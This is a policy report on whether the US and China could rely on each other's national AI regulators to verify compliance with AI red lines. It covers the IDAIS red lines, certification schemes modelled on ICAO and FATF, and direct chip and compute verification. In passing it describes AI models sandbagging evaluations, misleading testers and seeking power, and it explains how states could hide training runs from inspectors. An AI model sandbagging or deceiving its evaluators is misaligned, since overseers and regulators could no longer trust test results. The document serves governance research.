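# Relying on a Rival State's Own AI Regulators as Evidence That It Keeps to AI Red Lines

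## Red lines, verification and the role of national regulators

A red line for artificial intelligence is a limit on what an AI system may do, or be able to do, that states or experts agree no system should cross. A typical red line is that a system should not help someone build a biological weapon. Scientists have proposed several such limits, and the US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the risks behind them. If the talks ever lead to promises, each government will want to know whether the other is keeping them. The most obvious way to find out is to send inspectors to examine the other side's models and data centres, but neither government is likely to welcome that, because the models are commercial secrets and some of their uses are military.

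China and the United States already have officials who examine advanced AI. In China, providers of public generative AI services need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, based on a safety assessment. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. Britain and the European Union also have oversight bodies. China and the United States could each accept the findings of the other's officials as evidence that the other is keeping to the red lines, but people disagree about how strong that evidence would be.

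### The Beijing red lines

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five limits, and they said they would add more at later meetings.

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
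- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines, or how likely it is to do so.

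The other four red lines depend on the fifth, because regulators learn what a model can do largely by testing it. If a model could reliably mislead its testers, their results on weapons or cyberattacks would not show what it can do.

Much of the wording is open to interpretation. "Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" have no numbers attached, so two regulators could each report in good faith that a model had passed while applying different thresholds. The scientists asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was any real risk of a model crossing them. Most of the lines concern abilities, which a regulator can test for before release. But power seeking, which the scientists defined by what a system does, may show only once the system is in use.

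They looked first to national governments for enforcement. They wanted countries to begin at once to register AI models and training runs (the long computations that produce a model) above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, though they gave no figures. Registration was meant to let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and give them the means to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its regulations. This audit is close to jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies a state's regulatory system rather than individual companies or models.

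In this design, the national regulator therefore does most of the checking, and outsiders check the regulator. But the scientists spoke for themselves, and their statement does not bind any government.

### Direct and indirect verification

Verification is any process by which the states in an agreement judge whether the others are complying. This definition comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of which AI agreements states could check and how. The study calls the state trying to show its compliance the prover and the state judging it the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each state would play both roles.

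A verifier can do some of the checking alone, using satellite images and spies. These can reveal the broad outline of another state's activity, such as how many data centres it is building and how much electricity it supplies to them. They are much less useful for finding out what the computers inside are calculating, which is what an AI red line restricts. Harack and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs the prover's cooperation.

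Cooperation can be direct or indirect. In direct verification, the verifier or an international body examines the models, records or facilities itself. In indirect verification, the verifier relies on an intermediary that has examined them, usually the prover's own regulator. Verifiers tend to want direct verification. Provers tend to want indirect verification because they believe that the openness needed to prove their compliance will also make them less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, an inspector who can confirm that a model is harmless may also learn how its makers built it. Since each state in a mutual agreement is both verifier and prover, each has a motive to demand inspections abroad while refusing them at home.

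Direct verification of AI also needs equipment that is not yet in place. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations with the tools of 2025, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expected only limited success with rules about AI-enabled weapons, even after that effort. One scheme they describe for verifying computations would require special hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and trusted to run confidential tests. Indirect verification relies on regulators that already exist, so it needs none of this hardware.

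### From the developer to the rival government

In indirect verification, the developer tells its regulator about a model, the regulator tests the model, and the government passes the result to the rival government, which decides whether to believe it.

Suppose two states have promised that no AI system under their jurisdiction will substantially help anyone make a biological weapon. A company in one of them finishes training a new model. Some weeks later, the other state receives a two-page report in which the company's national regulator describes a test of the model. The regulator reports that it gave planning tasks to volunteers with some training in biology, and that those who used the model did no better than those who used a search engine. It concludes that the model does not cross the red line.

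That conclusion depends first on what the company handed over. The regulator may have tested a version with its safeguards switched on while the company's own staff used one without them. The company may also have left out an alarming result from its own tests, or never mentioned a second model it had built. Registration should prevent this last case, but a threshold measured in computing power can go out of date. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that better algorithms will draw far more capability from the same amount of computing, and that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss. If both happen, a dangerous model could come from a training run too small to register, and the regulator could still truthfully report that every registered model had passed.

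Testing can go wrong even when the company is honest. A regulator with few biologists may set tasks that are too easy or irrelevant, and testers who question a model poorly may mistake a capable model for a harmless one. Some models may also perform below their true ability during a test. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Harack and colleagues list it among the open problems of model evaluation. Nor can testing prove that a model is unable to help make a weapon, since even a thousand failed attempts only make that more plausible and a single success refutes it. And if the company retrains the model a month later, the results no longer describe the model in use.

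The government then decides how much of the report to share abroad. It has legitimate reasons to withhold some of it, since the test tasks and the model's best answers might help a weapon-maker, and a full account of the model's strengths would help a rival's intelligence service. But a government with something to hide would make the same cuts. How far a rival can rely on the report depends heavily on who crossed the red line. In a company breach, a developer crosses it against its government's wishes or without its knowledge, so the government has at least some reason to find out and say so. In a state-ordered breach, the government itself approved or ordered the violation, so the officials who would have to report it work for the government that committed it. If the model belongs to the military, the civilian regulator may never have seen it.

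At the end of the chain, the rival government has to decide what two pages of reassurance are worth. That depends on how likely the same reassurance would have been if the line had in fact been crossed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(breach | clean report) = P(clean report | breach) × P(breach) ÷ P(clean report)

Suppose a verifier initially puts the chance of a breach at 20 per cent, and expects a clean report 95 per cent of the time if there has been no breach. If a breach would still produce a clean report 10 per cent of the time, because the regulator usually catches breaches and its government usually passes the news on, a clean report cuts the chance of a breach from 20 per cent to under 3 per cent. If a breach would produce a clean report 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 19 per cent.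 These numbers are made up, and nobody has good ones for any real regulator, but they show that the value of a clean report depends on how likely the verifier would be to receive one after a breach. The report's wording and apparent thoroughness matter only so far as they help the verifier judge that likelihood.

A suspicious government can also make the opposite error and reject a true report. Lim and Kok (2026) report, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", and China called the accusation groundless. George Chen, a consultant they interviewed, said that Beijing sees a zero-sum American mindset as the main problem. An official in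 Beijing who holds that view may read an American safety report, or an American request for one, as an attempt to gain an advantage in AI.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no binding agreement on AI red lines, and their statements to each other so far have mostly been about holding further talks. Their officials held the first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This came close to a red line, but it gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

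Contacts resumed when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that the two countries agreed there to a new round of talks on AI safety, whereas Lim and Kok report that the leaders discussed an official dialogue without formalising it.

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the dialogue now existed. He said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), although that description omits the earlier talks in Geneva. The same week Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly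 where it is". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just asked the UN Security Council for more, starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then moving on to ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments had agreed to set up the proposed incident line. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026) a communication channel for AI-related incidents, along with the dialogue, which has its next round in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) nonetheless write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments also did not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the United States calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "AI Dialogue".

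Both sides have since indicated some of what they want from the dialogue. In early November, Bessent expected it to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This matters for the second link of the chain, because a verifier who knows how a rival's regulator tests models can better judge what its results mean. The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), argued that the two countries must first agree on what counts as a major risk, or they cannot coordinate on anything that follows. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. None of this had been publicly settled by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due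 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement, and the claim needs better support before anyone relies on it.

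As late as 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) still listed the next round for that month. Abiri suggested that the two governments turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the presidents' next meeting is expected in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

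## The case for using national regulators as intermediaries

Private companies build most advanced AI, so supporters of indirect verification expect companies to commit most violations. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, noted that industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI that year, and the US government about $3 billion. A company that secretly crosses a red line can endanger its own country as well as that country's rivals, for example by building a model that helps a small group make a biological weapon. The national regulator therefore has good reason to want to catch the company, as the foreign verifier does, and is far better placed to do so.

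### What regulators can do that foreign inspectors cannot

A foreign inspector sees only what the host government and the company agree to show, but a domestic regulator may have the legal power to demand records, order tests and punish a company that lies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, cites Chinese, European and Californian laws as examples of binding rules on the use, transparency or testing of generative AI.

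Chinese regulators already use such powers heavily. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on Chinese AI law published soon after NeurIPS 2025, describes how they make developers filter training data and test models extensively before release, mainly to prevent subversive text. The post argues that if officials can make a company prove its model safe against 31 censorship risks, they can also make it test whether the model helps with biological weapons.

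American federal officials have less legal access than their Chinese counterparts. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too destabilising for cybersecurity to release publicly. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, some members of the Trump administration then began to favour a degree of regulation, which led to an executive order providing for 30 days of oversight before a model's deployment, though developers take part voluntarily. Legal access is therefore a better reason for Washington to rely on Chinese regulators than for Beijing to rely on American ones.

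Domestic regulators also ease the tradeoff between transparency and security. Some tests require access to a model's internal parameters or training environment, and if international inspectors had that access, a thief could copy their files. Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, to discover technological secrets. If only the domestic regulator examines the model, it can pass on a conclusion and keep the details to itself, an arrangement Trager and colleagues call a "firewall".

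Trager and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the firewall. Suppose the international rules require tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and an American company discovers how to get the same ability from a tenth of that amount. The threshold should then come down, but if American officials explain why, they reveal to China that the discovery is possible. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend the change without giving its reasons. The international body could also borrow the IAEA's precautions for handling national intelligence, such as private briefings for its head and a few trusted staff. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to help in some cases, but expect states to withhold the information in others.

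Governments also object to outside inspectors on grounds of sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements, and how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that concerns about access, verification and security will also complicate the new US-China talks. A government can avoid much of this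 dispute by relying on its own regulator, since no foreign official then has to enter a laboratory.

Working through national regulators can also start sooner. The IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, which Belfield puts at thirteen years after its founding. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments took about a month in late 1944 to negotiate the treaty that created the world's civil aviation body, but they accept that many negotiations take far longer. Some preparation could begin without a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together, and that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

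### How a state would earn a certificate

None of this shows the verifier whether the other side's regulator is any good. Trager and colleagues propose to find out through jurisdictional certification, run by a new International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would leave the policing of companies to national officials.

The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators, drawing on the expertise of companies and academics. Each state would then put the standards into its own law in whatever form suited it. China and the United States could keep very different rules on privacy or speech, as long as both met the minimum standards on shared dangers to public safety.

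Trager and colleagues sketch a version that licenses models, developers and data centres. A developer would need a licence to train and release a model above a threshold of computing power (they suggest 10^24 operations). Before training, it would send its regulator a description of the method, the data and the hardware. The developer or a third party would assess the model's dangers, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that the training took place on the declared hardware. The company would also need its own licence, which it could lose for poor security or past violations. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. Its operator would have to account for every such chip it bought and could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

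Trager and colleagues' threshold soon looked low. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times that threshold, and 10^26 operations had emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny by 2024. Trager and colleagues expected the IAIO to keep adjusting the number.

Once a state had adopted its rules, IAIO assessors would judge whether they matched the standards and whether the state could reliably enforce them. A state that passed would receive a certificate. The IAIO could, on request, do the technical monitoring itself for smaller states without the staff to oversee companies. Trager and colleagues expected China and the United States to build capable regulators of their own.

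Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each state would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state that lifted its ban to do business with an offender would risk losing its own certificate. This could fail if a very large market left the system, because other states might then drop their bans one after another.

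SCSP, another American think tank, proposes something similar, with peer review of national regulators and market consequences for states that break the rules. In either design, Washington and Beijing would have to trust the assessors to some degree. Trager and colleagues worry that states might use the monitoring to spy on rivals' leading companies, and that the major powers' interests in AI diverge more than they did over nuclear power or aviation. As a remedy, they consider reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That would give both governments a say in how the assessors worked, and probably a chance to obstruct them.

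### The models from aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues based the IAIO on three existing bodies that assess states. The closest model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Its auditors examine how a government oversees flying, including what its aviation laws are, how it issues licences and whether it resolves known safety problems. If they doubt that it can properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services, they can declare a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance and helps states that fall short. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

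The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves punishment to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can ban the airlines of a country that does not. China accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the country that issued it applies requirements at least as strict as ICAO's. Both governments therefore already let foreign regulators vouch for people and companies on which lives depend, provided those regulators meet a common standard, and both have kept the right to stop doing so.

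Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits whether member states follow its standards but has no power to punish them. If a state stops complying, other countries can turn away or detain its ships. Ships from compliant states may also face costly inspections and delays after calling at that state's ports, so shipping companies have a reason to avoid those ports.

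The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews both a country's laws and how effectively the authorities carry them out. It judges effectiveness by eleven results that a working system should produce. It puts countries with weak measures on public "grey" and "black" lists.

Trager and colleagues cite two results in favour of these systems. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold, and 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The aviation figure is more persuasive because it measures accidents, even if better aircraft surely explain part of the fall. The FATF figure measures compliance with recommendations, and Trager and colleagues admit that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering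 has declined. In this respect, AI red lines look more like money laundering than like plane crashes, which are public. A model that can help design a pathogen may give no outward sign until someone uses it.

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of FATF's risk group, still thinks finance is the right comparison for AI. *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) argues that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide, much as banks move money. She expects technical rules for AI to be obsolete within months, so she wants independent panels to judge companies and states by real-world outcomes. She thinks an understanding between Washington and Beijing is essential, but that only a broader group such as the G20 could keep up the pressure. Wagman helped to build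 the system she is defending, and she concedes that it is far from perfect.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman also writes that perfect verification is impossible, and that a pact should aim to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is the rational choice. Indirect verification is more likely to achieve this than to prove that no breach has happened. A developer that thinks its regulator has a one-in-three chance of catching it may decide not to risk its licence, even though the same odds would leave a foreign verifier with plenty of doubt.

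### Combining regulators with other checks

Belfield starts with the same national regulators but would give the international body more to do. Developers would protect their models from theft and notify their governments of large training runs, for which they might later need approval. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and independent testers would examine each model before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise these national systems. If the government institutes that test AI agreed on the best way to evaluate a particular danger, and their governments all wrote that method into law, it would become a common standard.

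The agency would also monitor compliance, starting with the least intrusive methods. Staff would first compare companies' published safety policies with the law and with independent testers' findings. Later they might send coded challenges to chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. This test would not require the agency to see what the chip was calculating. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres only after these steps, and might check a random sample of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield describes the difference from the IAIO as a matter of degree, with the IAIO mainly checking states and the agency checking companies and facilities.

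Only states whose regulation the agency had approved could import advanced chips in large numbers. This would be a strong incentive for a country that needs American or allied chips, but a weaker one for China, which already faced US export controls when Belfield wrote. Belfield argued that the plan would at least offer a way to loosen those controls if China could give verified assurances. Even so, Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely, because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at the controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure the allies about each other but would do little for red lines between the US and China.

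*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check. For example, the aim of "no help with biological weapons" might become a claim that a regulator had given an agreed set of tests to every model above an agreed size before its release. The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. A verifier could then combine a regulator's findings with other evidence instead of relying entirely on the regulator's honesty.

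Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a technical survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists as one of its limitations that it does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other's domestic enforcement was working.

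### Domestic law as a sign of good faith

A government can make its promises more believable by binding its own companies, and a rival can read a published law without sending an inspector. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* applies this argument to China. When the post appeared, none of the leading Chinese developers had published a safety policy, and DeepSeek had released the open-weight model V3.2 without documenting any safety tests. According to the post, American leaders were unlikely to take Chinese speeches about AI safety seriously under those conditions. A binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, might help bring those leaders back to negotiations.

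Passing a serious AI law is better evidence of a government's honesty than praising AI safety, which a government that intends to cheat can do as warmly as an honest one. A serious law slows the country's own developers, lets officials open company files, and creates records and a staff of people who might notice a breach. A government planning to cross the red lines has more reason to avoid all this, so a rival that sees a government pass such a law can raise its estimate of that government's honesty somewhat. The increase should be small if nobody enforces the law or if it exempts every project the government cares about, because such a law barely constrains the government.

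The signal is also weaker if the next government can easily withdraw it. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, as China Focus notes. Any Chinese official who had taken that order as proof that the United States was serious about AI safety had to reconsider. A statute is harder to undo, but the American statutes closest to what the post recommends for China were passed by individual states.

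Those state laws do overlap with Chinese rules in places. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* cites accident reporting as an example. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents, including theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a system. New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to report, and Chinese rules also require rapid reports of serious incidents. The two governments could make incident reporting one of their first minimum standards, since developers in both countries already face similar requirements.

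### Good rules and dangerous models

A state could have excellent laws and a well-staffed regulator and still be home to a model that crosses a red line, which assessors who study only the laws and the staff would miss. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his agency's visits to a lift company's regular inspections, and remarked that a notice of inspection by the building's owner might not have the same credibility. This objection to self-inspection has support in China too. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and notes that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data.

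Supporters of certification can reply that assessors can look at more than the rules. Trager and colleagues would have them judge whether a country's system achieves defined outcomes, as FATF does. An assessor might ask how many models the regulator had tested that year, how many had failed and what had happened to the ones that failed. The IAIO could also keep its own register of where advanced chips are and who owns them. If the register showed a huge cluster of chips and the regulator had no record of any training there, the assessors could ask what the cluster was being used for. A government that still had doubts could run its own assessments alongside the IAIO's, as the United States does in aviation.

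These additions would make a regulator's word more credible, but they would also reduce some of the secrecy that made indirect verification attractive. Rivals could learn from a chip register how much computing power a country has, and an assessor who reads test results may learn what its best models can do. States would have to decide how much secrecy to give up in return for more confidence. They may find this easier to negotiate in small steps than full inspections, because each side can see what it gets in return before going further.

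Assessing the regulator more thoroughly would not help with models outside its reach. Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, which excludes anything built under the state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. They do so because arms control is slow and often fails, and they hope that experience with civilian rules will make military ones easier to agree on later. Independence is also a problem. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* calls true independence unrealistic for regulators in China, though it considers competence, transparency and oversight plausible goals.

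Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a verifier puts the chance of a company breach at 15 per cent and of a state-ordered breach at 5 per cent. A certified regulator misses only one company breach in ten, but always gives a clean report when its own government ordered the breach. If there has been no breach, it gives a clean report 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clean report then cuts the chance of a company breach from 15 per cent to under 2 per cent. The chance of a state-ordered breach rises slightly, from 5 to about 6 per cent, because the report is evidence against a company breach but not against a state-ordered one.

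## The case that only direct checks will do

A regulator's report is testimony, so it is only as reliable as the honesty and knowledge of the people who wrote it. Some researchers think such testimony is not enough when a broken promise could kill many people or shift the balance of power. They want the government judging a rival's compliance to rely on measurements that its own inspectors have taken, or can at least check.

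Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an AI agreement. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They assume, pessimistically, that governments will be deeply involved in building advanced AI, and that a government may spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and billions more on deceiving inspectors. It might do so because the benefits of a powerful model go mostly to whoever builds it, while the danger falls on everyone. Scher and Thiergart therefore want checks that make cheating vastly harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

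A national regulator does little to stop a government that wants to cheat in secret. To hide 20,000 advanced chips, the government has to buy, house and power them and keep the staff quiet. It can get a false safety report just by ordering an official to write one. If it never tells the regulator about the project, it can get a clean report without anyone having to lie.

Scher and Thiergart write that test results reported by the developer give "very little confidence" on their own. A regulator's report is better evidence of whether a company has committed a breach, but if the state ordered the breach, the report is only another self-report. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that American, European and Chinese rules all include self-reporting, and that this does not replace external oversight. Ansari (2026)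 writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, Britain and the United States all lack an independent technical way to confirm how much computing power a developer used for training.

The case for accepting only direct checks depends on what kind of cheating the verifier expects. Scher and Thiergart plan for the most capable opponent and leave weaker ones to later work. A verifier that mostly fears reckless companies has much less need for checks that could withstand a billion-dollar deception.

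### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing it should contain. Rockwood, a lawyer at the IAEA for 28 years, describes in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* how the agency came to check for both. For the first two decades of full inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, inspectors mainly checked the material that states had declared, at the sites they had declared. In 1991 the agency discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Its member states soon confirmed that inspectors had a duty to look for undeclared material too. Hans Blix, who then ran the agency, compared the old approach to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to see there.

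The IAEA still reports its findings on declared nuclear material separately from its findings on all nuclear material. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had agreements that year giving inspectors wider access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

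An AI regulator that tests the models companies file with it is in a similar position to the IAEA in those 61 states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 advanced chips and its companies file twelve models in a year. The regulator tests all twelve, honestly and well, and finds that none crosses a red line. The chips can supply 876 million chip-hours a year (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). According to the companies' records, training and running the twelve models took 700 million, which leaves 176 million. The chips may have spent those hours on weather forecasts or stood idle. But a training run on 20,000 chips for 90 days takes only about 43 million chip-hours, so the companies could also have trained four more models and not filed them, and the regulator's report would still be accurate.

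The regulator could narrow the gap by auditing the data centres as well. But if the army has another 20,000 chips that aren't in any records, the audit could account for every declared chip-hour and still miss a large model trained on them.

Under the IAEA's standard agreement, nuclear inspectors must make full use of the state's own system of accounting for nuclear material and avoid needless duplication, but they must also verify that system's findings with "independent measurements and observations". Inspectors applying this approach to AI would read the regulator's files and then count the chips themselves.

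### Chips, data centres and computations

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, have worked out what a verifier would need to establish. Their scheme covers large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and has four parts:

- the state trained and used its declared models in the way it described;
- those models have the properties that the agreement requires;
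- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- the state has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

A regulator's test report mostly covers declared models, but a government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie about a declared model but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A government that knows this will build the hidden data centre, and the verifier will miss it nine times out of ten. Raising the 95 per cent to 99 through better testing of declared models would make no difference.

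The search for hidden chips comes first. In the simplest method that Scher and Thiergart describe, which needs no new technology, each government declares its data centres and how many AI chips they hold. Inspectors visit, check a random sample of the chips and install cameras to see whether any leave. New chips are fairly easy to follow, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The millions already in use are harder to follow because, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, no one has tracked them centrally.

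They would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, and a few thousand chips are easy to hide among ordinary computers. They think searching for buildings might work if the only sites that mattered were those with more than about 50,000 chips.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what they are being used for. The operator could keep a log of every large job. Inspectors would re-run a random sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust, to check that the results match. They would then add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done, as in the chip-hour example. Inspectors could also use power meters to detect whether supposedly idle chips were busy.

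Scher and Thiergart also like the cruder method of limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Inspectors might let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but it could not usefully join a large training run, in which chips constantly send one another corrections to the model. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the company's code.

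Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could check all four parts of their scheme by itself.

| Layer | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip did | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
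| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals, for comparison with declared work | The analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Results depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it, and the target will resent it |

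Several mediocre layers of verification can work well together. If three layers each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 78 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower because some failures would have a common cause. For example, a government that staffs its secret project only with loyal people weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

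Even this scheme relies partly on testimony from whistleblowers and interviewees, but the government has not chosen them to speak for it. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and reporting channels that can survive heavy state surveillance.

### Why scale is easier to check than behaviour

Most of these methods measure how much computing a state does. A large training run needs buildings, electricity and thousands of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced kinds. For these reasons, the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing one of the most promising things to verify. The board points out that even a model's own developers find many of its properties hard to verify, because nobody can yet read them reliably from the model's inner workings. A model that can help design a pathogen uses the same kind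 of chips as one that cannot, and may draw the same power.

Even scale is not simple to measure if the operator is trying to hide it. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but the data centres were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, and power readings alone are not enough to distinguish a training run from a climate simulation.

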